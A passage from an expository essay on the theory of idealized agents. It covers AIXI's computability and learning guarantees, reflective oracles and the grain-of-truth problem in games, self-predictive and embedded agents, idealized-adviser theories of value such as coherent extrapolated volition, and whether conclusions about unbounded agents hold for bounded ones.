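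If the true environment μ is in the class, AIXI learns to predict it. The average ξ always gives the observed percepts at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives them, and a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that its predictions then converge to the true ones. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the total prediction error is at most proportional to log(1/w(μ)), which is the length of the shortest program for μ. AIXI can therefore make about ten times as much error in a world with a 1,000-bit program as in one with a 100-bit program, however many rival hypotheses there are. But the guarantee covers only what follows the actions AIXI takes, so if it never opens a door, it may stay wrong forever about what is behind it.

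No program can run AIXI. Some programs in the class never produce their next percept, and because of the halting problem, no general method can tell a stuck program from a slow one. We can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and add up the weights of those that have produced a given series of percepts. The total rises toward ξ, but we can never tell how far below ξ it still is. Functions that a program can approximate from below like this are *lower semicomputable*. AIXI's class consists of the lower semicomputable environments, and ξ is one of them.

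AIXI's choices are harder to compute than ξ, because AIXI has to compare the values of different actions, and the order of two estimates can keep changing as the calculation goes on. According to Meulemans and colleagues, exact AIXI is not *limit computable*, which means no program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's choice. Such a program exists if we accept actions that are only nearly optimal.

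### Why AIXI is not one of its own hypotheses

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) suggests that AIXI reduces the conceptual problems of artificial intelligence to purely computational ones. An older argument by Hilary Putnam gives a reason to doubt this.

In 1963, Putnam used a diagonal argument to show that no computable method of prediction can learn every computable pattern. Given any program that estimates the probability of the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence by running the program at every step and writing down the digit to which it assigns the lower probability, or 0 if the probabilities are equal. The sequence is computable because the program is, yet the program never gives the correct next digit a probability above ½.

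A learner that can learn every computable pattern must therefore be uncomputable, as AIXI is. That protects AIXI from Putnam's sequence, but only because no environment in its class can run it. Imagine an environment called Contrary that offers two actions, works out which one AIXI will take, and pays 0 for that action and 1 for the other. AIXI would earn nothing there. If Contrary were in AIXI's class, with a starting weight of w, a contradiction would follow:

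1. Contrary predicts every reward correctly, so AIXI's credence in it never falls below w.
2. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions, so the total future reward it expects falls toward 0.
3. In Contrary the other action would pay 1 at once, so AIXI always values that action at w or more.
4. AIXI takes the action it values most, so the reward it expects never falls below w. This contradicts step 2.

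Contrary is therefore not in the class. A class that includes simple modifications of everything in it cannot contain AIXI's choices, because it would then also contain Contrary. The argument assumes that AIXI's choice is definite. If AIXI tossed a coin to decide, and Contrary ran a copy of AIXI with a separate coin, AIXI would earn a reward about half the time and there would be no contradiction.

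The same difficulty arises in an ordinary environment that contains two AIXIs, even if nothing in it is designed to defeat them. Each is part of the other's environment, so neither environment is lower semicomputable and the convergence theorem no longer applies. The two agents might still predict each other well, but the theory gives no reason to expect it, even after an unlimited number of encounters.

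### When players learn to predict each other

In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied learners who play the same game with each other forever. The players start out unsure of each other's strategies and always choose what is best given their current beliefs. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching strategies, and in an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player's prior has a grain of truth about the others' strategies, then for any ε above zero, play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium.

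The condition is easy to meet in small examples. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player expects the other to cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and to defect from then on. The best reply to these beliefs is another strategy of this kind, so each player's strategy is among those the other considers possible. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer among the strategies they consider.

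Adding the missing reply to the class doesn't solve the problem. Once Bob considers Ann's new strategy possible, his beliefs change, so his best strategy may change to one that Ann has not considered. If she adds that one, her best strategy may change in turn. The players need a fixed point, a class of strategies that already contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

John Nachbar proved in 1997 that, for many games, no class of strategies can contain each player's best strategy given their beliefs, include simple variations on its members, and still be one the players can learn to predict. In matching pennies, for example, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails in each round, and Ann wins if the coins match, while Bob wins if they differ. Suppose Ann's best strategy, given her beliefs, is a rule with no randomness. Bob could use the rule that works out what Ann's rule will show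 and shows the opposite. This change is so simple that a reasonable class containing her rule should also contain his. If Ann could learn to predict every strategy in the class, she would learn to predict Bob and start to match him, but his rule ensures that the coins never match.

Tossing a coin would help, but players who maximize expected reward have a reason to do so only if their options are exactly tied. In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young added a tiny random amount to each payoff, which makes the probability of an exact tie zero, so the players never randomize. They cannot both predict each other and choose well, because each would exploit the other's predictable moves. Foster and Young proved that such players almost never learn to predict each other.

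### An oracle that can toss a coin

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described their *reflective oracle*, a way to produce ties where consistency requires them. It answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" The program may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

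Leike and colleagues test this on a program that queries whether it will output 1 with probability above ½. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Kleene's recursion theorem allows the program to make a query about itself.

| Probability that the oracle answers yes | Probability that the program outputs 1 | Answer the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | No |
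| 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |

The oracle follows its rules only in the middle row, so it must answer yes with probability ½, and the program outputs 1 with probability ½.

The box that responded to a published probability had no correct forecast because it could react to the exact number. This program receives only the oracle's answers. It could narrow down its own probability by asking about ½, then about ¼ or ¾, and so on, but the answers stop being informative when it asks about the exact value. Demski and Garrabrant compare the reflective oracle to the more familiar hierarchy of oracles, which it replaces, where each oracle answers questions about programs that use only weaker ones.

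The oracle's answers lose some information. If a program never outputs anything, the oracle still has to treat it as if it output 1 with some definite probability, which it can choose freely. Its answers therefore cannot solve the halting problem. If they could, a program could use them to calculate, without tossing any coins, what the oracle would answer about it, and then do the opposite.

Fallenstein and his co-authors proved that reflective oracles exist, using a fixed-point argument that gives no method for finding one. Leike and colleagues supplied a method:

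1. List all the questions that anyone could ask the oracle.
2. At stage k, consider every table that assigns a probability of "yes" to each of the first k questions, in multiples of 1/2ᵏ.
3. Run the programs in those questions for k steps, using the table whenever they consult the oracle, and discard the table if the results contradict it.
4. Extend a surviving table to stage k + 1. If no extension survives, go back and try another table.

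Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the search can return to any given stage only finitely often, and its answers eventually settle. The oracle is therefore limit computable, but as with a logical inductor's prices, there is no general way to tell when an answer is close to its final value.

### Agents that can expect to meet each other

Leike and colleagues then replaced AIXI's hypotheses with all the environments that programs can compute using one reflective oracle. The new class includes every computable environment. It also includes the weighted average of all the environments in the class, because the oracle fills in the probabilities left undefined by programs that run forever without giving an output.

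The agent's choices have to be computable with the oracle too. Suppose it values going left at 0.7 and going right at 0.5. It can write a program that outputs 1 with probability

(0.7 − 0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.6

and ask the oracle whether this exceeds ½. It goes left if the answer is yes and right if the answer is no. If the two values are equal, the program's probability is exactly ½, and either answer leads to a best action. The agent therefore never has to find out whether two values are exactly equal, which no finite calculation could always settle. An environment that contains several such agents is in the class, so each of them has a grain of truth about the others. This is the first solution of the grain-of-truth problem for a large class of strategies.

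This result does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because each theorem makes an assumption that the class doesn't satisfy. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, explain that Nachbar's theorem requires every random strategy in the class to have a similar deterministic counterpart, and that some strategies in the new class have none. Foster and Young change the payoffs by arbitrary real numbers, and most real numbers are not computable even with the oracle. The oracle can also influence the agents' beliefs enough to make two options exactly equal in value. Both replies are correct, but they don't help players whose payoffs do vary in the way Foster and Young describe.

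A grain of truth is also less useful when the players don't know what game they are in. In an example from Leike and colleagues, Ann and Bob play matching pennies. Ann repeats heads, heads, tails, while Bob always shows heads, so Ann wins two thirds of the rounds. She could win every round by always showing heads, and Bob could do better by showing tails more often. But each started with a high credence that any departure from their routine would lead to zero reward forever, so neither tests this belief. They never reach an equilibrium, although both have a grain of truth and choose what is best given their beliefs.

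Leike and colleagues avoid such traps with Thompson sampling. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current credences, acts for a while as if that were the true one, and then picks again. This makes it explore enough to overcome a bad prior. If all the agents in a computable game do this, then for every ε above zero, the probability that each agent is within ε of its best reply approaches 1. Such strategies can be limit computable.

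The 2016 paper claimed to solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and don't explore on purpose, but did not fully prove it. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of that paper's three authors, gave the missing proof. They also found that the players don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian, as the earlier paper had claimed. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the next round end up showing heads about half the time, although they aren't designed to randomize.

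All these results assume that the players consult the same oracle. This is a strong assumption because many reflective oracles exist, and when a question has several consistent answers, the choice between them can determine what the players expect of each other. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify for separate agents. They suggest it might be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

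### Learning to predict one's own actions

A single agent can more plausibly use the same oracle for itself and its environment. This matters for agents that learn about themselves by observation. AIXI doesn't learn about itself this way, because it works out its future actions by planning them.

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agent called Self-AIXI that does less planning and more predicting. It has one weighted average over environments and another over policies, which are rules for choosing actions. It treats its own past actions as evidence of which policy it is following. It chooses the action that it expects to bring the most reward if it afterwards behaves as it predicts it will. Each choice is at least as good as the predicted behavior, and later predictions take any improvement into account. In experiments, a computable approximation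 of Self-AIXI did better than one of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two others.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers. Meeting this assumption is the grain-of-truth problem again, which they left open, and Wyeth and colleagues have since shown that a reflective oracle provides a suitable class. The second is that the agent is "sensible off-policy", a technical condition on what it expects after actions it does not usually take.

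Wyeth (2025) objects in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that this condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. In Wyeth's example, an agent on an island wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. Arriving is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0. If the agent's credence that it would swim is only 0.4, jumping in is worth 0.4, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI would jump, because it plans to swim and assumes it will carry out the plan. Wyeth proposed a theorem that replaces the technical condition with a clearer assumption about self-trust, but later marked the theorem as broken because the agent may undervalue actions it does not take.

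Epsilon-exploration eventually makes an agent try actions it would otherwise avoid. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) use it to show that Self-AIXI can come within any chosen margin of the best performance without the technical condition. They prove the same for a new agent, AIQI, which has no model of the environment. AIQI predicts only the total reward that will follow each action, and takes the action with the highest prediction except when it explores. It still needs a grain of truth, because its future rewards depend on its own later choices. Kim and Lee also use a reflective oracle to provide one.

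These results compare the agent with the best it could do from its present situation. This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because a disaster the agent has already suffered does not count against it. An agent that explores at a fixed rate forever will eventually try a fatal action if one is always available.

An agent that takes its future obedience for granted also has problems. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into these rooms, planning each time to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn from experience that it misbehaves there, and so would stay out. The swimmer stays on the island because of the same doubt about its later conduct.

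### A single model of actions and percepts

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. A simpler idea is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole history, so that a single program must account for both actions and percepts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls the resulting agent joint AIXI. Researchers had long assumed that it would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no earlier detailed analysis.

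Joint AIXI, like AIXI, is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them describes its actions correctly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They test the agent in an environment that copies each action, so the agent sees 0 when it does 0 and 1 when it does 1.

Ordinary AIXI is certain to learn this. If the copying environment has a weight of, say, 1/1,024, AIXI gives any run of correct copies a probability of at least 1/1,024, however long the run is, so the probability it gives to the next copy must approach 1. Joint AIXI has no such guarantee, because a hypothesis can gain credence by predicting the *actions* well, even if it predicts the percepts badly. Wyeth and Hutter adapt a 2011 theorem of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to show that for some series of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the run of copies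 falls to 0, and it never becomes reliably confident of a pattern that a person would notice almost at once.

The repair is to normalize the agent's predictions. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities that Solomonoff's prior gives to 0 and 1 as the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Normalization divides each by their sum. If the agent gives the correct copy a probability of 0.6, the wrong symbol 0.001, and no further symbol 0.399, normalization raises the correct copy's probability to 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this change the agent learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the adversary picks. Together, the two theorems imply that the original agent's lasting doubt in the copying environment is almost entirely about whether the history will continue, rather than which symbol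 comes next.

Neither theorem settles how joint AIXI would behave. The repair may not work for environments that involve chance, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful actions. Those actions must be uncomputable, but this doesn't rule them out, because joint AIXI's own actions are uncomputable too.

### Treating one's own choice as evidence

Meulemans and colleagues developed the idea of a single model much further in November 2025. Their *embedded Bayesian agent* considers whole universes, each of which generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. It updates its credences in these universes after each percept and each action, so it can learn from its own actions about the rest of the world, including other agents that may resemble it.

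An agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a possible twin. Each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $4 and the other gets nothing. The agent is 90 per cent sure that the other player runs the same program and will make the same choice. If the other player runs a different program, the agent considers the two choices unrelated. If the agent has no idea yet what it will do, its credences are as follows.

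| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.475 | 0.025 |
| Agent defects | 0.025 | 0.475 |

Given that the agent cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.475/0.5 = 0.95, so cooperating is worth 0.95 × $3 = $2.85. Given that the agent defects, the other player cooperates with probability 0.05, so defecting is worth 0.05 × $4 + 0.95 × $1 = $1.15, and the agent cooperates. An agent that does not treat its own choice as evidence has a single credence p that the other player will cooperate. It values cooperating at 3p dollars and defecting at 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1 dollars. Defecting is worth $1 more whatever p is, so this agent defects.

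The calculation follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news for the agent to learn it had taken. Causal decision theorists reply that the agent's choice does not cause the twin's, so cooperating just gives up a dollar. Meulemans and colleagues prefer the evidential approach because it allows cooperation with the twin, and because it fits AI systems built on predictive models, which estimate what tends to follow an action and cannot easily represent causal intervention.

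Meulemans and colleagues' main theorems assume a grain of truth about the entire universe, including the agent. If this holds, the agent comes to predict both its percepts and its own actions accurately. In games, such agents approach what they call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. These beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. An agent that always cooperates with its twin may go on believing that the twin would answer defection with defection, because it never defects and so never tests the belief.

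Ensuring that the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses is unusually hard, because that universe depends on the agent's prior. A different prior can lead the agent to act differently, which changes the universe it has to learn about. Meulemans and colleagues solve this in two ways. One uses a reflective oracle, and the other uses a new construction, the *reflective universal inductor*, which is a predictor that can make predictions about programs that use it. They prove that this inductor exists for a class that includes every computable universe.

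They also show that the belief in similar agents need not be an extra assumption. If two different agents each take 1,000 bits to describe, describing both takes about 2,000 bits. Describing two identical agents takes only 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to copy them, so Solomonoff's prior gives a universe with identical agents far more weight than any one universe with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. The proof does not imply that this information is enough to justify cooperation in a particular game.

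Researchers disagree about how much the single model matters. Meulemans and colleagues see the link between beliefs about oneself and beliefs about the world as a basic difference from Self-AIXI. Wyeth argues that with a reflective oracle the two kinds of prior differ by at most a constant factor, so each agent could learn what the other assumes at the start. With enough evidence, the factor stops affecting predictions of what actually happens. But in a single game against a twin, the agent has no time to learn, so its starting credences can decide its choice.

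An agent that predicts itself well becomes almost certain of its next action, which brings back the chess player's 0/0. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the 0/0 by requiring every finite history to have some positive probability, but conclusions based on a very small probability can still be wrong, as in the cosmic-ray example. Wyeth lists what happens in such cases as an open problem.

All the agents in this family are unbounded, even the limit-computable ones. Wyeth came to doubt that the theory of AIXI can deal directly with limited computing power, because an agent like AIXI would have no use for a calculator or a scratchpad.

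## Can values be defined by what a fully informed agent would want?

AIXI receives its goal from outside, as a stream of rewards, and the chess player values a win at 1 and a draw at 0.5. Neither model explains what makes a goal worth having. Many philosophers have tried to explain this with another ideal reasoner, proposing that something is good for a person if a fully informed and rational version of that person would want it. If no reasoner can be fully informed, this definition may not work.

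### From wanting to advising

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who must choose between milk and water. He craves milk, but it would make him feel worse, while water would make him feel better. This is true whatever he believes, and he could learn it from experience. In Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie is what he would want himself to want if he knew everything about himself and his situation, imagined it vividly and made no mistakes in reasoning.

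The phrase "want himself to want" is deliberate. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an article by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, gives the example of someone who plans to see a film and has good reason to look up when it starts. A fully informed version of her would already know the time and so wouldn't want to look it up, but would still advise her to. Such theories therefore treat the ideal agent as an adviser, not as a model to copy.

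Michael Smith used a similar device in 1994 to explain reasons for action. As Baker formulates Smith's theory, a person has most reason to do whatever her omniscient, perfectly rational counterpart would do or advise in her situation. Looking back on that work in 2024, Smith still held a similar theory of value.

On these theories, people can be wrong about what is good for them, as Lonnie is, even if nothing has value independently of people's attitudes.

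### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a similar idea as the goal of a superintelligent AI. It begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is to have box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. An AI that gave him box A would follow his instruction without helping him.

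Under the full proposal, the AI should work out what everyone would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed together for longer. It should act where the resulting wishes agree. The third condition goes well beyond correcting factual mistakes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. If he would be horrified by the decision once his hatred faded, Yudkowsky would not count the decision as part of Fred's volition.

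Yudkowsky did not expect people's volitions to be clear in every case. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolation's outcome is. *Muddle* is how much a volition contradicts itself, as when Fred would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. All three weaken the case for the AI to act, and they weaken the case for "do this" faster than the case for "don't do that". If our distant future selves had an 80 per cent chance of treasuring cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying it. If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should stop rather than guess.

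Others have since proposed versions based on one person's judgment. In 2012, Paul Christiano suggested defining an AI's goal by what a person would conclude in a simulated environment with enormous computing power and as much time as needed. *Alignment do what I would have wanted you to do* applies the idea to language models. One reader called it a reinvention of Yudkowsky's proposal, applied to a single person. Another objection was that the internet contains only fictional examples of what a trustworthy superintelligence would write, so a model trained to predict text would produce more fiction.

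An AI designer also needs a definition that a machine can approximate. In a comment on Muehlhauser's article, Yudkowsky imagines a philosophy student who advises a chess programmer to make the program play wise, well-informed "good moves". But the programmer needs a test for winning positions that a computer can apply. With such a test, a program that searched every line of play would play perfect chess. No computer can finish that search, but the program has something definite to approximate.

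### Can one mind compare every life?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the philosophical version is unworkable. His premises are that one can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. If the adviser lives all of Lonnie's possible lives in turn, then by the thousandth it will have had a first love in hundreds of them, and it can no longer find out what first love is like for someone without those memories.

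The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and get all its memories back at the end. But remembering life as a monk alongside a thousand other lives is very different from being a monk, and the adviser may judge that life by standards the monk never had. Sobel adds that the process might drive the adviser mad. Even a sane adviser might be so used to its own perfection that it thinks its ordinary counterpart would be better off dead.

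Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in 1995 by considering the adviser's personality. Norlin's (1995) review of her article describes a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined obtuseness. Unlike choosing an ice cream flavour, which barely changes your tastes, this choice decides which sensibilities you will have. To fully appreciate both lives, an adviser would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible.

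*Against utilitarianism*, a discussion of Sobel by the writer Gwern, collects several replies. Anton Tupa argued that an adviser can judge a life from facts about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it. Stephen Campbell argued that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise. One reader pointed out that he could easily judge a day with a good book to be better than a day of being beaten up by baboons. Gwern answered that it is also easy to see that some programs halt, although no method can determine this for every program. The comparison is a good one because Sobel's argument doesn't threaten ordinary judgments about lives, but a theory that *defines* a person's good by the adviser's verdict needs a verdict in the hard cases too.

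Yudkowsky questions whether living a life always makes someone a better judge of it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat this as a reason to give him any. That seems right, but then the definition needs a standard of good judgment to separate experiences that inform the adviser from those that corrupt it, and the adviser was supposed to provide that standard.

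### What would an impossible adviser advise?

Full information may be impossible for more general reasons, in which case the definition refers to no one. There may be no totality of truths for the adviser to know, or Baker may be right that an omniscient agent cannot deliberate.

On the standard account of conditionals about what *would* happen, any conditional whose "if" part is impossible is automatically true. So if omniscience is impossible, "if Lonnie were omniscient, he would advise water" and "if Lonnie were omniscient, he would advise milk" are both true, and the definition makes both drinks good for him rather than neither. The agent in the five-and-ten problem went wrong by relying on conditionals that were true in a similarly empty way.

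A defender can avoid this by dropping omniscience and asking what Lonnie would want as he learned more and more. Each stage is possible, even if there is no final stage at which he knows everything. But this gives a definite answer only if his wants eventually stop changing and end up the same whichever way he learns.

### When the order of learning matters

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that fully informed agents would all want the same things. The values people develop depend on whom they meet and which books they read first, and this may still be true of someone who eventually reads every book.

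Suppose Clara will either give $10,000 to charity or buy a grand piano. Her concern for strangers is a number between 0 and 1, currently 0.5, and she will donate if it ends up above 0.5. Two experiences would affect it. Reading a brilliant novel in praise of selfishness would halve it, and a month of volunteering in a hospital would add 0.3.

| Order | After the first experience | After the second | Clara's choice |
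|---|---|---|---|
| Novel, then hospital | 0.25 | 0.55 | Donate |
| Hospital, then novel | 0.80 | 0.40 | Buy the piano |

She has had the same two experiences in both cases. Even if she keeps alternating between them, her choice depends on when she stops, because her concern approaches 0.6 after each month in the hospital and 0.3 after each reading of the novel.

When an agent updates by Bayes' theorem, the order in which it receives a given set of evidence doesn't affect its final credences. But there is no comparable rule for how reading a novel should change what someone cares about.

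Carlsmith sees no further fact that would settle whether the novel should be excluded as a kind of brainwashing. Clara would say it shouldn't be, once she had read it. We could let her present attitudes decide which experiences count, but she may be torn about this too, and she could then never be wrong about it. Letting her idealized attitudes decide would be circular, like a group choosing its voting system by using the best voting system. It also isn't enough that the person who comes out of a process approves of it. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing because it led to more paperclips.

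### Settling for less than full information

The adviser model explains why Clara should look up film times, but it faces Rosati's other objection, that a person may not care about what her adviser cares about. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, narrows the gap by noting that the adviser cannot want Clara to have a desire that would be irrational for her. She needs some rational way to acquire the desire, so the adviser's recommendations depend on what it could reliably convey to her. This makes the advice something she could rationally accept, but facts that the adviser knows and cannot convey no longer have much influence on it. The problem of authority is still unresolved. Zhuang (2025) argues that Railton's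 account has difficulty explaining, without circularity, why the adviser's wishes should have any authority over the person.

A second reply is to require less information. Lonnie needs to know only what milk and water would do to him. Norlin suggests that "full information" could mean everything a person is *capable* of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept that. Mark Murphy noted in 1999 that a more modest requirement might avoid both Rosati's and Sobel's criticisms.

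It is hard to specify which information to include. Baker points out that it can't be all the facts relevant to what Clara has reason to do, since that is what the theory is meant to define. Bernard Williams suggested avoiding this circularity by counting a fact as relevant if knowing it would change what she is disposed to do, given her desires. But whether a fact would change this may depend on what she has already learned, so the order of learning can matter here too. Another option is to include only what people of her time could discover, but Don Loeb pointed out in 1995 that what is good for a person would then vary with the science of the day. Even if a smoker in 1850 was dying of lung cancer caused by cigarettes, the theory could not count the cancer as a reason they were bad for him.

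### Where many idealized selves agree

Muehlhauser and his co-author consider a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of Clara, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths, and let them vote and trade with one another. No version has to live every life, so none needs amnesia, and the vote turns their conflicting advice into a decision.

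However, no member of the parliament has the experience to compare its own life with all the others. If most paths lead to madness, most members chosen at random would be mad. If the simulations are detailed enough, the members may also be people whose welfare matters. Someone also has to choose the voting rules and select the members from many possible paths, since even ten experiences can come in 3,628,800 different orders.

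Muehlhauser and his co-author accept some of these defects because they regard Yudkowsky's proposal as a way for an AI to find out with reasonable accuracy what is of value to a person, not as a definition of value. But a method can be accurate only if there is something for it to be accurate about. David Enoch made a related point about watches in 2005. We keep a watch's battery charged because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch *determined* the time, any reading would be correct, and we would have no such reason to care about the battery. So if the parliament is only an instrument, we still need another account of what is good for Clara.

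A more cautious approach is to rely only on conclusions that nearly all the versions share. Clara's two possible selves disagree about the piano, but presumably both would rather donate or buy the piano than burn the money. Carlsmith thinks such agreement is likely, since few of his own idealized selves would want to spend their resources on eating as many bricks as possible. This approach doesn't require an omniscient adviser or a privileged order of learning. It also fits Yudkowsky's rule that an AI should listen more readily for "no" than for "yes". I think it is the most defensible version of the idea, but it gives up the claim that there is always an answer. It rules out burning the money but doesn't settle whether Clara should choose the charity or the piano. Carlsmith concludes that she has to make such choices herself, and can treat her possible selves as advisers she is free to ignore.

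An AI that had to run the world on her behalf could not leave so much open. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a response to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, Carlsmith aims only to control the motivations and options of AI systems well enough to use their labour safely. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* likewise defines success without assuming that AI systems are "aligned" in the usual sense. People could then put off asking what they would want with full information, but would have to keep control of the systems in the meantime.

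## When do conclusions about unlimited agents hold for limited ones?

Nobody will ever build AIXI or a fully informed adviser, but alignment researchers use such models to draw conclusions about systems that people do build. Some of these conclusions also hold for a machine with limited time and memory, while others fail under any limit. Chess is the standard example in the dispute over which conclusions hold, partly because intelligent people were once very wrong about it.

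### Poe and Shannon on chess

In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a touring chess automaton, must have a person hidden inside. He was right, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that a machine could do calculations because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but that it could not choose chess moves because no particular move has to follow from a position.

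Claude Shannon's 1950 paper, the first on computer chess, included a method for choosing perfect ones:

1. List every legal move, every reply to it, and so on until every line of play ends. A rule that declares a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move ensures that every line does end.
2. Score each final position 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss.
3. Work backwards. When it is the program's turn, a position is worth as much as the best position the program can move to. When it is the opponent's turn, it is worth as much as the worst.
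4. Play the move that leads to the highest score.

No computer could finish this search, so Shannon described programs that look a few moves ahead and estimate who is winning, for example by counting pieces. It took 47 years and several more ideas before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Defenders of unbounded models accept that a solution of this kind may leave decades of work to do. But an unbounded agent can do anything a bounded one can, so a problem that has no solution with unlimited computing has none with less. Someone who cannot say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing is in Poe's position, and faster hardware will not help. On this view, alignment researchers are also in this position, because they cannot yet write a program that would reliably do what people want, however powerful the computer running it.

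A limited agent may be able to solve a problem that an unlimited one can't if the problem includes other reasoners, because the problem may then change as computing power grows. In Scriven's example, a predictor tries to foresee what an avoider will do, and the avoider tries to work out the prediction and do something else. The predictor can succeed if the avoider is slower, but if both have unlimited time, neither finishes its calculation.

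### Unlimited computing is only one assumption

Shannon's method also assumes that the program knows the rules and can see the whole board, which unlimited computing power does not guarantee. AIXI, for example, has unlimited computing power but starts out not knowing which environment it is in.

Many models also place the agent outside its world. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" and note that they have to be larger than their environment. This assumption is separate from unlimited computing power, so more computing power may not make a conclusion carry over to a real agent. In Hutter's AIXI model, for example, nothing in the environment can damage the agent's calculations. AIXI's guarantee of accurate prediction therefore does not cover a robot that can drop an anvil on its own processor, even if the processor is made faster.

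A model of an agent with unlimited computing power may also remove the difficulty it was meant to explain. Suppose an agent must decide whether to build a successor. With unlimited computing power, it could simulate the successor exactly, see everything it would ever do, and build it if the results were good, so it would need no theory of trust. But to simulate its successor step by step, the agent must have more computing power than the successor. It can therefore approve only weaker agents, while the case we wanted to understand is a successor at least as capable as its builder.

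### Vinge's principle

The simulating agent ignores a limit described in *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment. In any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Anyone who could predict where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Its programmers were weaker players, so they had to give up knowing its moves in advance.

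The programmers still had good reasons to run the program. As Yudkowsky explains in *Vingean reflection*, they knew how it searched through possible games, and could infer that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively. The stronger they believed the program was, the more confident they could be about the result, though they would be less sure of its next move.

Vinge's principle is a claim about bounded agents. One reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through all its calculations on paper. This is right if time doesn't matter, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second. At one position per second, a person would need more than six years to reproduce a single second of its search. Two unbounded players would both play perfectly, and each could foresee the other's moves except where several were equally good.

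Anyone who studies successors with an unbounded model therefore has to add the restriction deliberately, by requiring the agent to approve its successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling agents meet this requirement by trying to prove that *every* action the successor takes will be safe, which is how they run into Löb's theorem. Their model is still unrealistic, and the obstacle may come partly from its reliance on proof, but it keeps a real problem that an agent able to simulate its successor doesn't face.

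### Does the ideal do the same thing as the real reasoner?

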